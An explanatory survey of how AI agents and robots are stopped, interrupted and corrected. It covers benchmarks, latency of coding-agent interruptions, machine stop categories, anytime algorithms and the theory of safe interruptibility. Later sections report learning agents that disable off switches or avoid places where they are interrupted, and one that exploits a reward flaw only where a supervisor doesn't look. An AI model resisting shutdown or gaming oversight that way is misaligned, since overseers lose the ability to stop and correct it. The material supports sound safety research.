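| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained about as helpful, but most of the language models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they could quit, so there was little helpfulness to lose. The researchers also used a setting that makes the simulated tools as likely as possible to expose mistakes. On everyday tasks, an agent can rarely rule out every harmful consequence, so the same rule could make it quit far too often. The experiment included no safe tasks that would show how often this happens.

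### Asking for help

An agent that asks a question instead of quitting may still be able to finish the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs and provides a tool for asking a person. With complete information, language models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4–24%.

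The benchmark also penalises needless questions, because an agent could otherwise do well by asking about everything, which would leave the person with most of the work. Its score combines the share of missing items that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that were necessary. An agent that finds four of five missing items by asking 50 questions gets 80% and 8% on these measures, and a combined score of 14.5%. After reinforcement learning with rewards based on this score, a 32-billion-parameter language model was better at choosing when to ask.

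Agents also keep going after they have enough evidence that they can't succeed alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted 12 kinds of obstacle into programming tasks that agents could otherwise solve, and recorded 19,371 runs with eight language models. For each run, they marked the step by which the agent had enough evidence that it needed outside help. Nearly every run that needed help reached that point, usually within a few steps, but a third continued until the agent ran out of budget. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected came after that point.

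Giving agents a tool to report the problem reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. When a language model ignored the tool, a separate monitor could report the problem instead. With the monitor, the success rate nearly tripled once someone had removed the obstacle.

The reporting tool worked much better here than the question tool did in HiL-Bench, possibly because the problems were easier to notice. An obstacle makes commands fail repeatedly, but an agent can guess a missing detail without seeing any error.

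### Stopping early to save computation

For many programming tasks, a failed run only wastes computation. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a simple rule for such tasks. At every turn, the language model estimates whether it can still complete the task, and the software ends the run if not. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of ending runs that would have succeeded, at 6.6%.

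Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the saved tokens are used. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the rule saves half the tokens in the 40 failed runs but also stops 3 runs that would have succeeded. If all runs use about the same number of tokens, the savings are enough to attempt about 20 more tasks, of which the agent would solve about 11. If other tasks are waiting, the rule is a clear gain. If there are only the original 100, the agent can only use the savings to retry the failed tasks, which are probably harder than average.

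A retry can reuse work from the failed attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites an analysis in which 54.9% of failed programming runs stayed close to an approach known to work, so it studies what a new attempt should keep from the old one. It trains its failure predictor on progress within a run as well as on the final result. It measures this progress by replaying the agent's commands and checking how many of the initially failing tests the unfinished code passes. Keeping partial work saves effort, but it can also carry the original mistake into the new attempt.

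### Choosing a response to an alarm

Stopping is only one possible response to an alarm. Suppose the delivery robot's chance of success falls to 70% after an alarm, while success is still worth 10 and a crash −40. The other numbers in the table are also assumptions.

| Response | Chance of success afterwards | Cost of the response | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 70% | 0 | −5 |
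| Replan | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ask a person | 98% | 3 | 6 |
| Retreat to the loading bay | – | 1 | −1 |
| Halt | – | 0 | 0 |

Here the robot should ask. If waiting for an answer subtracted 8 points instead of 3, asking would be worth only 1 point and replanning would be better. If the alarm came from a twisted camera, a new plan would leave the chance of success at 70%, so with nobody to ask, the robot should halt. And if the robot were standing in a fire exit, where halting might subtract 5 points, it should retreat first. The robot can also combine responses, for example by moving to a safe place and asking from there.

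Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), software for building agents, offers a simpler choice. ADK's *Interface ReplanPolicy* controls what the planner does if a group of agents finishes its work without producing an expected output:

- FailStop ends the run immediately with an error message.
- Replan tries to work out the remaining plan again from the current state.
- Ignore continues with the old plan.

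Suppose a group of agents is preparing a travel report. If a decorative photograph is missing, Ignore is reasonable. If a search for train times fails but another source may have them, Replan is suitable. If the next step is to pay for a ticket and the user's approval is missing, FailStop is safer.

The setting has no option for asking or retreating, so developers have to build these separately. It also responds only to missing outputs, so an agent that returns a made-up train time triggers none of the three responses.

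## How is a running agent interrupted from outside?

When nothing inside the agent detects the problem, as when the delivery robot heads for fresh varnish, a stop rule can't help and the interruption has to come from outside.

An interruption passes through five stages. First, the cleaner presses the red button, which sends a signal. The signal takes effect when some part of the robot reads it, which may be a moment later. The robot then follows its interruption policy, for example by braking. It saves what it will need afterwards, such as its position and the address on the parcel. Finally, someone decides whether the robot should resume the delivery, do something else or drop the task. A robot that responds instantly can still do harm if it stops in the wrong place, or if it sets off again while the cleaner is standing in front of it.

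### How often do people interrupt agents?

The best data come from programming agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one user message. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one in advance, so they have less need to interrupt.

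Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. One likely reason is that the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and a user who waits until the end of such a turn to object does so very late.

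An agent can also take many actions between user messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of about 10 actions per user message, and sometimes more than 100.

It is less clear how much agents reduce the need for interruptions by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The developers in the latter data are volunteers working on public projects, so they may not be typical.

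### How long does the agent take to respond?

If an agent reads signals only between plans, its replanning interval sets the longest delay before it responds. A robot that acts 50 times a second in blocks of 16 actions can take up to 16/50 = 0.32 seconds to respond. The average delay is half that if the signal comes at a random moment. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may travel 32 centimetres before it reacts.

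A language-model agent may read new messages only between tool calls, and a single call can last ten minutes if it runs a large set of tests. Suppose an agent makes nine calls of 10 seconds each and one of ten minutes. The average call lasts 69 seconds, but a message sent at a random moment has an 87% chance of arriving during the long call, so the average wait before the agent can read it is 4.4 minutes.

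This wait may be acceptable for an ordinary correction, such as "use the other test database". It even helps, because the agent finishes its current action and is in a known state when it reads the message. But the wait is far too long for an urgent stop. A shorter replanning interval reduces the delay, but it can also make a robot less successful at its task, and it doesn't help if the program has frozen. In Anthropic's data, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude Code was slow, hanging or doing too much.

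Urgent stops need a separate mechanism that doesn't wait for the planner or the policy. On a robot, an emergency stop button can act directly on the circuit that powers or brakes the motors. In software, a separate program can end the agent's process.

The interruption must also stop everything the agent has started. If the agent launched its tests on another computer, ending its own process may leave them running. Many agents also delegate work to subagents, which could keep working if only the main agent is stopped. In the data of Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code delegated work this way in 48% of its sessions.

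### Three ways to stop a machine

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but not always the quickest. IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for the company's robot arms.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
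| 0 | However it can without power | Removed immediately |
| 1 | In a controlled way, using its motors | Removed once it has stopped |
| 2 | In a controlled way, using its motors | Stays on |

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second. Its motors can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, while friction alone slows it by 0.5. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is the rate of slowing.

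| Type of stop | Distance before slowing | Distance while slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors brake, signal read every 16 actions | up to 32 cm | 25 cm | up to 57 cm |
| Motors brake, signal read at every action | up to 2 cm | 25 cm | up to 27 cm |
| Power cut immediately, robot coasts | 0 cm | 100 cm | 100 cm |

Cutting the power immediately gives the longest stopping distance here. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. Many machines have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails, which can make a category 0 stop much shorter. Even with these brakes, an arm that holds a part with an electromagnet may drop it.

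Category 0 works even if the control program has failed. Category 1 needs a working controller to brake, so designers can back it up with a timer. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes such an arrangement, in which the motors bring the robot to a halt and the controller removes the power after about one second.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for a shutdown when there is danger, but category 2 is not. This makes sense because a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

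### When standing still is dangerous

All three categories end with the machine at rest, which is not safe for every machine. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when its remote operator interrupts it. If it brakes hard, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, it stops in its lane after 5 seconds and 75 metres. Another driver then comes round a bend at the same speed and sees it 100 metres ahead. That driver travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to react and needs another 75 metres to stop, for a total of 120 metres, so the second car hits the first at about 56 km/h.

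A better interruption policy is to steer onto the hard shoulder and stop there. Unlike a power cut, this requires the car's perception, planning and steering to keep working for several more seconds, and a fault in one of them may have prompted the interruption. Designers therefore need several interruption policies and a rule for choosing among them. The car could pull over if its cameras work, and otherwise slow down in its lane with its hazard lights on.

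A receding-horizon controller can prepare for interruption with a terminal constraint. If a car's plan must always end with the car parked on the shoulder, the rest of the current plan is a ready-to-use interruption policy, as long as traffic behaves roughly as predicted.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave software broken. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 40 files and a user halts it after 25. The program no longer runs, because some files use the old name and others the new one. The agent could finish the renaming before it stops, or restore the 25 files. Databases use the second method, grouping related changes into a transaction and undoing the whole group if something interrupts it. But if the user pressed stop because the agent was deleting the wrong files, finishing the task would delete more of them. The stop signal should therefore include an urgency level.

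### Getting an answer from an unfinished computation

In an older sense of the word, a computation is interruptible if it has a usable answer whenever someone stops it. Such an algorithm is also called an anytime algorithm. For example, a route planner is interruptible in this sense if it finds some route quickly and then keeps improving it. A contract algorithm, by contrast, must be given its time budget in advance and may have no usable answer before the budget runs out. For example, a planner might choose its planning horizon H to fit a budget of 8 seconds and compare the routes only at the end.

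Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed how to build an interruptible algorithm from a contract algorithm. The contract algorithm runs with a budget of 1 second, then restarts with 2, then 4, 8 and so on, and the answer from the last completed run is always kept. *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* gives the example of an interruption at time 14. The runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds finished at times 1, 3 and 7, and the 8-second run is still going, so the available answer comes from the 4-second run. If the agent had known the deadline, it could have used all 14 seconds on one run, 3.5 times as long as the 4-second run.

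The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes.

| Run in progress | Would finish at | Longest completed run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |

When the interruption comes just before a run of 2ⁿ seconds finishes, the ratio is

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

At its worst, the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last completed run approaches 4 but never reaches it. So after the first second, the agent always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. At the worst moments, about half of that time has gone into the unfinished run and about a quarter into the last completed one.

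If each budget is b times the previous one, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1). Doubling gives 4, while b = 1.5 and b = 3 both give 4.5. Zilberstein et al. proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of budgets gives a worst ratio below 4 on a single processor. They also worked out the best sequence when the agent knows how likely each deadline is.

Even a rough forecast can help. If the agent expects an interruption at time 14, it can multiply every budget by 14/15. The fourth run then lasts about 7.5 seconds and finishes at time 14, which reduces the ratio to 1.9. If the interruption comes slightly early, the ratio is still below 4.

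The factor of four often reduces the quality of a plan only slightly. A planner that compares every sequence of five possible actions needs five times as long for each step added to its planning horizon H, so cutting its time to a quarter shortens H by at most one step. The method works only for computations that the agent can safely start again. It can't be applied to driving a robot across a hall, because earlier attempts have already moved the robot.

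### Can a language model stop thinking when told to?

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models behave like anytime algorithms, although they were not designed to. These language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave mathematics and programming problems to openly available models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then cut off their reasoning at between 10% and 90% of its full length and made them answer.

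Accuracy generally rose the later the reasoning was cut off, so the models were close to anytime algorithms in this respect. But after an early cut on a hard problem, the answer could be ten times as long as usual because the model kept reasoning inside it, sometimes in code comments on programming tasks. Software that needs a quick answer therefore has to limit the length of the reply as well as close the reasoning section.

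Wu and colleagues also tried asking the models to answer faster without forcing them to stop. This did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on harder ones fell by up to 30%, largely because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately. When the request came after 90% of the reasoning, some models took longer than they would have without it.

### Keeping the record consistent

To continue after an interruption, an agent needs a transcript that shows what happened. In AgentScope, a software framework for building agents, the developer's program can interrupt a running agent by cancelling its task, either during the language model's reasoning or during a tool call. The cancellation uses a standard Python feature and takes effect when the running code next hands back control, so a tool in the middle of a long calculation can delay it.

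To interrupt an agent that is paused while it waits for the user's approval or an outside tool, the program sends it an interruption event. The framework then discards the waiting state, adds a result marked as interrupted by the user to the transcript for each unanswered tool call, and ends the reply. The user can continue the conversation straight away.

The added result matters because many language-model services reject a transcript with a tool call but no result for it. It also prevents the language model from assuming that the call succeeded. However, as with rewinding, a call marked "interrupted" may already have had an outside effect, such as sending a payment, so the agent should check before trying again.

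AgentScope ignores the event if the agent isn't paused. A stop button that sends only this event would therefore do nothing while the agent is working, which is when the user is most likely to need it. The button has to work both when the agent is paused and when it is working.

Even with a saved record, the delivery robot's old plan may no longer be valid, because the cleaner may have pushed the robot aside. The robot should replan, and it should also wait for a separate start command after she releases the button, because she may still be in its way.

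### Changing the task partway

Many interruptions give the agent new information and let it continue. Wu and colleagues tested this by correcting the problem statement while a reasoning model was working on it. In one programming problem, the correction was that a jury's scores start at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. The models' reasoning often contained doubts about the correction and then returned to the original problem.

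The researchers reduced this problem by adding a short passage after the correction, written as if by the model, stating that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two sets of easier mathematics questions, but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. Continuing from the correction usually took less reasoning than starting again.

Training language models to accept every correction would be unwise, because an attacker could put the same reassuring passage on a web page that the agent reads. A safer approach is for the agent's software to mark which messages come from the user, in line with Orseau and Armstrong's condition that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specified.

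Changing course is harder for an agent that has already acted. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on 165 tasks in working copies of websites, with three kinds of interruption. An addition gives the agent a new requirement, a revision replaces one, and a retraction withdraws one. If the delivery robot could follow such messages, a user might tell it "collect a signature too" (addition), "take it to the other reception desk" (revision) or "you don't need to wait for a signature after all" (retraction).

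In one experiment, the agents started without some of the information they needed and received it in up to three messages during the task. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Language model | No messages | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
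| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

The figures in the first column are low mostly because of the missing information. The rise from left to right shows how well each agent used the messages, and the Claude models gained the most. The study cites DeepSeek's slight decline after the third message as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the decline is one task out of 165.

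The experiment with one added requirement better shows how much extra work an interruption causes. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22 of the 165 tasks without the message and 91 with it. Of those 22, it failed only one when it received the message. The interrupted runs took about 10 actions on average, compared with 11 for the others, so the agent seems to have built on its earlier work instead of starting again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took only about one more action with the message than without it, but wrote 22% more tokens. Much of this extra work went into tasks it failed either way.

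In one map task, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After it entered a starting point and requested directions, the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported the times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field, had the site recalculate the route, and then compared the times.

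Like the robot that the cleaner has pushed aside, the web agent has to compare its surroundings with its new instructions before it carries on. A retraction can require more work. If a shopper no longer wants gift wrapping and the agent has already ticked the box, the agent has to untick it as well as drop the requirement from its plan.

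## Does a learning agent come to avoid interruption?

A learning agent can come to avoid interruption. If interruptions reduce its reward, behaviour that prevents them earns more, and some learning methods will find that behaviour. Other common methods ignore interruptions.

### A robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even on dry days.

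The reward function correctly ranks carrying above sorting. The bias arises because the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task. The same bias could lead a robot to block or disable its stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data, an apparently easy remedy, can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a ramp is icy on one trip in five, and someone stops the robot whenever it starts to slide. Once those trips are deleted, the ramp never appears slippery in the data.

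### Interruption as imposed behaviour

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the history so far calls for an interruption (for example, 1 if someone has just pressed the button and 0 otherwise)
- an upper bound θ on the probability that the agent responds
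- an interruption policy, which picks the actions during the interruption.

The scheme resembles an option, except that the agent doesn't choose when to start it. An interruption operator then mixes the two policies. The probability that the agent takes action a is

θI × πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

where πᴵᴺᵀ is the interruption policy and π the agent's own. Suppose the cleaner presses the button, θ is 0.9, the interruption policy is to brake and the robot's own policy is to drive on. The robot brakes with a probability of 90% and drives on with a probability of 10%.

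θ is not the chance that someone presses the button. It is the chance that the agent obeys a press, and Orseau and Armstrong count both I and θ as part of the agent, not of its environment. In the robot's records, a forced stop looks like any other action. The robot can learn that braking in the hall earns nothing, which is true, and still learn that driving on earns more.

This works only if the interruption acts entirely through the agent's actions. A warehouse robot meets this condition if it drives indoors under remote control. If a person picks it up and carries it instead, its position changes in a way that none of its actions explains, so the interruption is part of the environment again.

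### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

If θ were 1 from the start, a robot that people always stop in a certain place could never try its own action there, and so could never learn what that action is worth. θ therefore has to start below 1 and rise slowly enough for the robot to keep trying every action in every state. The robot does this by acting at random with a small probability ε, which falls over time. One suitable pair is

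ε = c / log t and θ = 1 − c′ / log t

where t is the number of steps so far, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the robot obeys 86% of button presses at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1 million. It would reach 99% only after about 10⁴³ steps. With c′ = 0.01 it already obeys 99.9% at step 1,000, and the proof still holds, but the robot then tries its own action so rarely that learning could take far too long.

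θ can also depend on the number of visits to each state, n, as 1 − c′/√n. With c′ = 1, the robot obeys 99% of presses in a place it has visited 10,000 times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. In practice, a robot would also need an emergency stop that always works, and the proof doesn't cover that stop.

A safely interruptible agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, for every I and every interruption policy, there must be some θ rising to 1 for which the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The two policies are compared from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. The strong version requires the difference in value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time.

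### An example in which avoidance pays

Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that the policy with the highest reward under interruption can fail this test. A robot starts in an office, where it can stay for 0.9 points or go to the hall for 1. In the hall, it can work for 1 point or stand still for 0, and an interruption forces it to stand still. The discount is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much with each step of delay.

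Without interruptions, going to the hall and working is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points and staying in the office forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should go to the hall.

Now suppose θ = 0.5, so that people stop the robot in the hall half the time. Its first step there earns only 0.5 points on average. Even if nobody stopped it after that, going to the hall would be worth

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

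Later interruptions lower the true value further. Staying in the office is worth more, at 1.8, so a robot that maximises its reward under interruption never enters the hall. It remains 0.2 points short of the best policy for a world without interruptions, so it isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

### How far ahead must an agent look to avoid interruption?

The same example shows how avoidance depends on the planning horizon H. Suppose the robot uses receding-horizon control, replanning at every step, and its model includes the interruptions in the hall. For now, its plans have no terminal value.

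With H = 1, the robot compares 1 point for going to the hall with 0.9 for staying. It goes to the hall however high θ is. With H = 2, its two best plans are:

- go to the hall, then work: 1 + 0.5(1 − θ) = 1.5 − 0.5θ
- stay in the office, then go to the hall: 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4

If θ is greater than 0.2, the second plan is better, so the robot stays in the office for one step and then replans. It chooses the same plan each time and never enters the hall, even though every plan ends with going there.

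| θ | Go to the hall, then work | Stay, then go to the hall | Choice with H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.40 | Go |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.40 | Go |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.40 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | Stay |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | Stay |

A short horizon is still poor protection against avoidance, because many tasks need a long one. A learned terminal value V can also make the robot's choice depend on interruptions beyond the horizon. With H = 1, the robot then compares 1 + 0.5V(hall) with 0.9 + 0.5V(office). If it learned V from interrupted trips, and V(hall) is more than 0.2 points lower than V(office), it will stay in the office without predicting any interruption.

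Leaving the interruptions out of both the model and V is more reliable. The robot then plans as if θ were 0, so it goes to the hall for any H, no matter how often people stop it there.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Many agents learn without a model. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then updates its estimate to

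(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where γ is the discount, α is the learning rate (how far the estimate moves at each update), and the maximum is over all actions a′ that are possible in s′. Sarsa updates it to

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, since it learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent may be doing something else. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of what the agent does.

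Suppose α = 0.1 and both methods have learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. Going to the hall is worth 2 points, and staying in the office for a step is worth 1.9. In the hall, working is worth 2 and standing still is worth 1. The robot goes to the hall, and someone stops it there.

- Q-learning uses the value of working, the best action: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.
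- Sarsa uses the value of standing still, the forced action: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95.

If the other estimates don't change, three interruptions in a row reduce Sarsa's estimate for going to the hall to 1.86. That is less than the 1.9 for staying, so the robot starts to avoid the hall. Q-learning's estimate stays at 2.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Under these conditions, Q-learning converges to the same values with or without interruptions. Sarsa learns the value of the interrupted policy and isn't safely interruptible.

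Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change: it draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. In the example, it would use the value of working, so its estimate would stay at 2. Safe Sarsa has the same guarantee as Q-learning.

This is necessary only if the agent keeps learning after people start to interrupt it. The guarantee also does not give an agent a reason to protect its button. If the shortest route runs over the button's cable, a safely interruptible robot may well drive over it.

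### An agent for every computable environment

Because an agent in the real world can't revisit a small set of states forever, Orseau and Armstrong also studied an idealised agent, adapted from a design by Lattimore and Hutter, that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent has a list of all such environments, finds the first one that matches everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for it. From time to time it acts at random for a while to rule out environments that match only by luck.

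Interruptions can cut these experiments short. In the original design, the agent starts one with probability 1/t at step t, so θ can rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which reaches 62% at step 1 million. Orseau and Armstrong made the experiments more frequent, which allows θ to reach 93% by the same step. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

Nobody can build this agent, because its calculations are uncomputable. The proof is still a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off because shutdown would lower its expected reward.

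Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all learning methods are easy to make safely interruptible. Their example is policy search, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward without necessarily estimating the value of each action. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., it should avoid starting a long delivery at 1:55. A robot that plans as if it will never be interrupted would set off anyway, so scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

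### Testing agents with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two neural-network learning methods in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The way to the goal leads through a narrow corridor, where an interruption stops the agent half the time and holds it until the attempt ends. Each attempt lasts at most 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route and stepping on a button.

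A2C, an on-policy method, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. This agrees with the theory, although the proofs cover only methods that store values in tables, not neural networks. The researchers trained each method 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after a small change to the program. When an interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, the program had to record "up". If it recorded "left" instead, the agent would learn that moving left in the corridor gets it stuck. Q-learning therefore leads an agent to ignore interruptions only if the records show the action it actually took.

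### The objective decides

The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't fully explain these results, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) attribute the results to what each method optimises. They consider any process that can replace an agent's action, including one that inspects the whole policy first.

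Q-learning's equations describe the best policy for a world in which the agent's actions go through unchanged, so its solution does not depend on what replaces those actions, provided the agent still tries everything often enough. Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, has the same solution. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for replacements of future actions but not of the current one.

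An evolution strategy, a form of policy search, tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It has no equations that could remove the effect of interruptions, so it adapts to them fully. This partly answers the open question about policy search, since methods that use only total reward do learn to avoid interruptions when doing so increases that reward.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in three small environments. One was the warehouse with the off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random. In the third, which tested oversight, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and in reality, and a random 10% of the time it got the opposite of its choice.

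| Where | Completes the task honestly | Exploits a flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent received a reward of −3. The last column of the next table gives the average reward implied by each method's final policy.

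| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Average reward under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, where they tried to exploit the flaw in the reward and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy exploited the flaw in reality but not in the simulation, which earned more than never exploiting it (1.8 on average). Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behavior makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

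The whisky results show that an agent that ignores interruptions, because it assumes its chosen actions will always be carried out, also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Designers can make Q-learning avoid such damage and still ignore interruptions by choosing which action the program records. If the program records the action the agent intended, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. The designers would have to record intended actions for damage but not for interruptions. This remedy doesn't work when the replacement action depends on the agent's whole policy, as in the oversight test.

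In the off-switch test, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training, so its "No" is less certain than the others.

### When several agents learn together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. The cars earn reward for driving fast and lose some for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, unless Bob's car is so close that Adam fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because the penalty for this is smaller than the loss from driving slowly. Adam is then afraid to brake even when it snows and he needs to.

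With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the original definition no longer fits. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that every agent keeps trying all its actions and that interruptions don't change how it updates its values after a given state and action. Q-learning meets these requirements if every agent sees all the others' actions and learns a value for each combination of actions.

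Interruptions can change what agents learn when each sees only its own actions, even with Q-learning. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If interruptions force it to play 1 with 90% probability, it plays 0 in only 1% of rounds. The first agent then earns less from playing 0 and, because it can't see the second agent's actions, learns a lower value for 0.

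El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if agents receive a signal whenever an interruption has affected any of them and discard those steps. Discarding data is safe here, unlike with the icy ramp, because the interruption depends on the situation before the action, not on the action's result. But it can waste a lot of data. If people try to interrupt both agents at every step and each obeys 90% of the time, only 1% of the steps remain, or 0.01% with four agents.

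### Hiding the interruption in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the loss of reward from the agent. Pressing the button connects the agent's sensors and motor commands to a simulation, where the agent continues its task and keeps earning reward. Meanwhile, a person steers the real robot to safety.

Returning control to the agent is the difficult part. If it regained control of the robot immediately, it would be away from its task and lose reward on the way back. A copy of the agent that can't learn therefore drives the robot back first, while the original stays in the simulation. The two merge only when the robot reaches a place with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

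Riedl and Harrison tested this on a small grid, where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. Interruptions moved the agent to another cell, which made them part of the environment, so Q-learning's guarantee didn't apply.

| Condition | Reward per attempt of 1,000 steps | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
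| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
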